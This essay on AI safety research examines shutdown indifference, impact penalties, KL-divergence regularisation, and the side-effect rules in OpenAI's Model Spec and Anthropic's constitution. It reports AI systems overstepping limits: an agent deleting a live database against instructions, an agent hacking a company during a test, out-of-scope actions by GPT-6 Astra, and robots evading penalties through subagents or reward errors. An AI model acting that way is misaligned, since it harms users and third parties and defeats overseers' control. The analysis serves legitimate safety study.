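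Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, proposes a different way to make shutdown unimportant to an agent. His agent has preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens from when the agent starts until it shuts down. Given two ten-minute trajectories, it might prefer the one in which it moves more boxes, but it has no preference between a ten-minute trajectory and an hour-long one.

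An agent can lack a preference between the two runs without valuing them equally. If it values them equally, a small bonus for one makes it prefer that one, so a slight error in the compensation for utility indifference gives it a reason to seek or avoid shutdown. An agent that lacks a preference can still lack one after one of the runs gets the bonus.

The agent also needs a way to choose when it doesn't know how long it will run. As Hudson describes the proposal, it decides as if nothing it does can affect how long it will run. The weight it gives to each possible running time doesn't change from one option to another. It therefore doesn't spend effort on delaying a shutdown.

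Hudson objects that very unlikely events can then strongly influence the agent's choices. For example, a robot might give equal weight to running for a minute and running for a day, although the chance of a shutdown in the first minute is one in a million.

| Plan | Value if it runs for a day | Value if it stops after a minute | True average | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | about 10 | 5 |
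| B | 5 | 100 | about 5 | 52.5 |

The robot chooses B and nearly always gets half of what it could have had. According to Hudson, the same effect can lead to incorrigible behaviour. Thornley's condition also doesn't cover other instructions. Watering the plants and stacking a delivery may take equally long, so the robot can still prefer one request to the other and try to influence which one it gets.

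### Turner's estimates

In 2020, after about nine months of work on a series of posts about impact, Turner published how likely he considered several claims about AUP:

| Claim | Turner's credence |
|---|---|
| Agents with badly chosen goals tend to cause catastrophes because they have incentives to seek power | 70% |
| If so, the idea behind AUP (achieve the goal without gaining power) prevents catastrophe | 85% |
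| Some version of AUP solves the side-effect problem for a very wide range of real tasks, for agents less capable than people | 65% |
| For agents more capable than people, it is better to penalize gains in the ability to achieve their own goal than gains for other goals | 65% |
| A simple formula exists that avoids catastrophe | 25% |

The first two figures imply about a 60% chance that catastrophes come mainly from power-seeking and that the idea would prevent them. His figure for a simple formula is less than half that.

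Even then, Turner was not very excited about using penalties to restrain advanced AI. Competing developers would be tempted to leave out anything that added cost, and a single developer who dropped the penalty or set it too low could cause a catastrophe. He valued the research mainly for making people less confused about impact and power.

In October 2024, he wrote that the work had not yet mattered for advanced AI. He had expected such AI to come from robots and reinforcement learning, but it had come from systems that learn language and everyday concepts. He thought a robot built on one of these systems might break a vase by accident, but was unlikely to take a request to clean a room so literally that it broke the vase to save time. He still hoped AUP might one day help such agents check with him before doing anything drastic, though simply asking them to might be enough.

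Turner has also come to reject the assumption that an agent trained on a reward adopts that reward as its goal. In his later view, rewards shape what a system learns to do but may not make it search for the highest score. If he is right, an agent trained with an impact penalty may never look for ways around the penalty. The arguments about subagents and backups still apply to an agent that calculates the penalised reward of each plan and picks the plan with the highest, as most of the agents in Turner's 2019 grid worlds did.

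## Minimal change in language-model agents

A language model is a program trained first to predict text, using a vast amount of human writing, and then to carry out requests. It becomes an agent when a developer gives it tools, such as an email account or the ability to run commands on a computer. If a person tells the agent to "tidy this folder and leave everything else alone", that instruction is the whole minimal-change rule. It doesn't include a baseline, a deviation measure or a penalty weight, so the model has to work out from ordinary usage that it may move the files but not rewrite them.

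Developers write rules about side effects in plain language and train the model to follow them. During training, they also often penalize the model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself.

### Rules in plain language

An earlier edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025). This cleans the desktop but misunderstands the request. OpenAI wanted the model to consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask where appropriate. It also wanted the model to take extra care with actions that are difficult or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file, a concern that unreachability expresses numerically.

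Most requests to agents leave out nearly all the details. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the model should fill them in while "carefully controlling real-world side effects".

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values. The model should be faithful to what people intend, minimise harm, be honest and open, help people decide and act for themselves, and take care in its work. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty also covered only foreseeable effects, so both raise the question of how to treat an agent that never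 works out where a waste pipe leads.

Anthropic relies more on judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) directs the company's model, Claude, to keep to what people have asked and authorised it to do, as a conscientious professional would. If Claude notices a second bug while fixing the one a user asked about, it should mention the second bug but need not fix it. Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its argument changed. Claude should be especially careful before a destructive action, because that is when stopping to ask a person is most likely to be worth the delay.

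Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* acknowledges that Claude's outputs may not always live up to it, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports a similar admission from OpenAI about its current models. The constitution also doesn't fully fit some of Anthropic's specialised models.

### Simulations and helpers

An agent that believes it is in a simulation has an excuse to ignore everything outside its task. According to the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the 2026 edition of the Spec adds a rule that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly instructs otherwise, even if the task looks like a training run or an evaluation. Anthropic similarly wants Claude to be slow to conclude that a situation is unreal.

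The danger is real. CNA connects the scrutiny of the new Spec with OpenAI's disclosure that an autonomous agent had hacked an actual AI company, Hugging Face, during an artificial test.

thezvi finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, since the intended effects of an action should count as real too. If an agent has orders to send a warning to every customer and wrongly assumes that the customers are fictional, the intended effect does the damage.

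Another new OpenAI rule forbids GPT to get round a restriction through delegation or indirect action. This covers the case of Armstrong's robot, which avoided its penalty by building a second robot to walk down the short corridor. The rule relies on the model to recognise indirect action. That makes it easier to write than a formula that counts subagents, but harder to check.

### Who can waive the rule

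The Model Spec gives each rule a level of authority. Nobody, including developers and users, can override a root-level rule through a message. Developers and users can override a user-level rule, but only explicitly. A hint from the context is enough to override a guideline, the lowest level. For example, someone who asks GPT to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly permitted swearing.

In October 2026, OpenAI moved the principle "Control and communicate side effects" from root level to user level. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI also added clearer guidance on authorisation and on trade-offs between objectives. thezvi regretted the move but passed on an assessment by Anthropic's Opus model that it changes nothing in practice because of what users could already do.

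A good argument for letting users waive the rule is that a person who owns the files can reasonably say "delete whatever you like", and a fixed rule against side effects would then be a nuisance. But many side effects harm someone other than the user. A visitor who wants a box moved quickly can't agree, on the owner's behalf, to the destruction of a vase that is in the way. OpenAI's other rules on harm still apply when a user waives this one, so how well third parties are protected depends on whether those rules cover small losses as well as serious ones.

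### Earlier instructions and later ones

When two instructions conflict, GPT follows the one with higher authority, or the later one if their authority is equal. The 2025 edition of the Spec adds that if the model can't tell whether the user is following up or changing the subject, it should assume the earlier context still matters, where that is plausible. Under this rule, if the owner of the stereo speakers says "let the plumber in", the robot would assume that she still wants the speakers moved.

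thezvi discusses a user who tells GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse. If the user later says "order me a lava cake even though I told you not to", GPT should order it. If they just ask for a lava cake, GPT should check first. So the newest instruction wins, but only once the user has shown that they remember the old one.

He would like users to be able to bind themselves more firmly, or at least to make it much harder to change their minds. A firmer commitment would protect the user from a craving but also make a mistaken instruction harder to correct.

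Often the earlier information isn't an instruction. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells GPT to find chicken pad thai nearby and order it if it costs less than 20 dollars. GPT can see an old order confirmation that mentions a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI says GPT should ask whether to add a note about the allergy, and counts it as a mistake either to place the order without mentioning the allergy or to add the note without asking. On the *ceteris paribus* reading, the request contains no information about peanuts, so the agent has to ask or guess.

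thezvi considers the example poorly chosen, because pad thai normally comes with peanuts and someone with a severe allergy would be unlikely to order it. His broader complaint is that many of the new examples have answers that several considerations already point to, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

GPT doesn't always have to ask before using a preference the user stated earlier. Infobae describes a user who wants help comparing job offers and earlier said that predictable hours matter to them. GPT can use that preference if it states the assumption and lets the user correct it. This works better for a comparison, which the user can read and reject, than for a meal order, which may arrive before the user notices the mistake.

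The model may also predict that a user will regret a request, such as one to send an angry email. It can mention this, but it should not treat its prediction as "a decision the user has already made".

Under the 2025 edition, the model should do nothing if two root-level rules conflict. This makes inaction the safe default, as many impact penalties do, and it has the same weakness here as in the example of the car entering a bend. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records to a new server may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished or never started.

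### A penalty for moving away from an earlier model

Developers often train a language model to follow instructions with reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a scoring system trained on people's judgements rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The scores are most reliable for answers like those that people have judged, so developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model. Training then maximises

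average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π(*y*) is the probability that the new model gives answer *y*, and π₀(*y*) is the probability that the earlier one does. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(*y*) × ln(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*))

The sum runs over all answers. The divergence is 0 if every answer has the same probability under both models, and it grows as the probabilities differ more. The formula has the same form as an impact penalty, with the earlier model as the baseline and the divergence as the deviation measure.

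Suppose a model can clean up a desktop either by sorting the files into folders or by deleting them. The earlier version sorts them 90% of the time and deletes them 10% of the time. The reward depends only on how clean the desktop looks, so sorting gets 1 and deleting gets 2. The best policy multiplies each option's old probability by e^(*r*/β), where *r* is its reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The odds of deleting therefore change from 1:9 to e^(1/β):9.

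| β | How often the new model deletes the files | Average reward | Divergence | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.9% | 1.119 | 0.002 | 1.109 |
| 1 | 23.2% | 1.232 | 0.073 | 1.159 |
| 0.5 | 45.1% | 1.451 | 0.408 | 1.247 |
| 0.2 | 94.3% | 1.943 | 1.958 | 1.551 |

A high β keeps the new model close to the old one, but no value of β makes it delete files less than 10% of the time. The penalty preserves the old model's faults as well as its good behavior. To reduce the deletions, the developer has to correct the reward. If sorting scored 2 and deleting scored 1, a β of 0.5 would cut deletions to 1.5%.

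In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied the effect of a faulty reward. They trained language models to score well with one reward model and used a second to represent people's real judgement. As training moved the models further from their starting point, the second score rose at first and then fell. In their reinforcement-learning experiments, a KL penalty, which penalises divergence from the starting model, did not improve the second score that a model reached at a given divergence, and worked much like stopping the training early.

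### Why similar outputs can have very different effects

The KL penalty measures changes in what the model is likely to write, and the size of such a change is a poor guide to its practical effects. If the old model ended 90% of its reports with "Finished" and 10% with "Done", and the new one reverses these figures, the divergence is 1.76, although nobody is affected. If the chance that the model deletes a customer's database rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the divergence is only 0.036, about a fiftieth as much.

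A divergence penalty can fail to stop an agent from learning to exploit an error in the reward. Suppose the scoring system mistakenly gives a million points to some very unusual answer. Raising that answer's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand adds about 1,000 to the average reward but only 0.006 to the divergence, so no reasonable penalty weight β would prevent the change.

Long tasks make the difference easier to miss. If the old model would have taken a certain harmful step one time in a thousand and the new one always takes it, that step adds 6.9 to the divergence. That averages to about 0.003 per token over a record of 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the rest of the record may be identical.

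Effects can differ even when the divergence is 0. The command to delete a folder called "old" may be harmless on a laptop with a backup and disastrous on a company's server. If a developer gives an unchanged model access to the server, the model's outputs stay the same but their effects change. A penalty on effects would have to compare what happens after the commands run, so someone would again have to choose a baseline and a measure of distance.

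### Tests of drift, conflict and forgetting

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal it received. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues gave agents a goal in their opening instructions and then exposed them to competing goals. The best agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with additional supporting software, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model they tested drifted to some extent.

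As the text grew longer, the models became more likely to continue patterns in it, and this tendency was associated with drift. This suggests one way that a temporary instruction could become permanent. After a hundred steps on a side job, an agent's context contains a hundred examples of that job and only one sentence describing the main job. The models in this experiment are now old. Newer ones may drift less, but developers also give them longer tasks.

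Potham (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Adherence to Hierarchical Safety Principles*, tested what six models did when a task conflicted with a standing safety principle. The principle made the models worse at their tasks even when they could have completed them without breaking it. Some models also seemed to obey the principle mainly because they lacked the ability to break it. Similarly, the SafeLife agents with a high penalty weight did little damage because they did very little overall. A test of restraint therefore also has to measure whether the agent does its job.

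A new instruction can also make an agent stop following an earlier one. *Multi-IF* (He and colleagues, 2024) tested this by adding instructions over three turns of a conversation, with the earlier ones still in force. The average accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 87.7% in the first turn to 70.7% in the third. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues gave models complete instructions one piece at a time. Performance on six kinds of task was 39% lower on average than when the models received everything at once. The models often made assumptions early in the conversation and then relied on them too heavily, so forgetting was not the only cause of the drop. Still, a user who adds requirements as they think of them would see the same result.

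### Edits that nobody asked for

Programmers often check a coding agent's work by running tests, which show whether the program works but not whether the agent changed more than it had to. Suppose a function fails because one line has a plus sign instead of a minus sign. One agent changes the sign, while another rewrites 40 lines. Both versions pass the tests, but a person has to review all 40 lines in the second, any of which may contain a fault that the tests don't cover.

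If experimenters insert an error into the code themselves, they know the smallest repair and can compare the agent's edit with it. *Can It Edit?* (Cassano et al., 2023), a set of code-editing problems, includes a score for surplus code. But the number of changed lines is an imperfect guide to harm. Reformatting 40 lines may affect nobody, while changing one line that contains a bank account number could send every payment to the wrong person.

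Some unrequested changes are much worse than surplus code. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a user's live database during a freeze on changes, even though the user, Jason Lemkin, had repeatedly told it not to change anything without permission.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec. Such tests can cover rules that have no formula, including the ones on side effects. But a model that stays within its scope in a short written test may not do so several hours into a task, when an obstacle prevents it from getting the result.

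In autumn 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The UK AI Security Institute found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra sometimes took harmful, unrequested actions outside its scope in simulations. OpenAI did release GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

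### Does a model already know what "nothing else" means?

The optimistic view is that language models have largely solved the problem of choosing features. They can learn that vases matter more than air molecules without being told, because their training text includes so much writing by people who care about vases. That text also contains many requests, along with people's reactions when someone does too much or too little. Turner drew on this view when he doubted that a robot built on a language model would break a vase to save time. It also fits Naiff and Goel's hope that a machine could learn people's idea of impact without learning everything they value.

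If this is right, it is less of a problem that telling large changes from small ones requires knowing what people care about, because the model has already learned much of this. An agent told to paint cars pink would understand that it is fine for owners to notice the colour but that the paint must not spread.

The pessimistic view is that understanding an instruction doesn't ensure that the model acts on it. In the desktop example, the old model usually did what the user meant. After training with a careless reward, it deleted the files 94% of the time, and the calculation didn't require it to forget what "clean up" means. Developers can easily create such rewards by accident, because they can check automatically whether a program passes its tests, but checking that nothing else changed takes much more work.

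A model under strong pressure to follow the wording of an instruction will find readings that nobody intended, while one under strong pressure to satisfy the intention may replace the request with its own theory of what the user wants. OpenAI warns against both failures in the new Spec, including a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". An agent rewarded for completing instructions could also gain by influencing which instructions it receives, like the robot that talks its owner into watering the plants. The new Spec includes a section on actively supporting oversight, correction and shutdown, which thezvi welcomed, but training has to instil that support too.

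Small failure rates matter more as agents take more steps. If an agent stays within its scope at 99.9% of steps, and each step is independent, it has a 37% chance of completing a thousand steps without a violation. Real steps aren't independent, and most violations are trivial. But an agent searching hard for a way past an obstacle is most likely to leave its scope where doing so would help it finish.

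The optimists are probably right that ordinary language is a better source of features than any list a designer could write, but that doesn't explain why capable models still exceed their scope. One way to find out is to show a model a record of its actions and ask whether the user had authorised them. If it wrongly answers yes, it has misunderstood the limits, and clearer instructions or better examples may help. If it correctly answers no, it understood the limits but exceeded them anyway, so the developer should look for the fault in what training rewarded.
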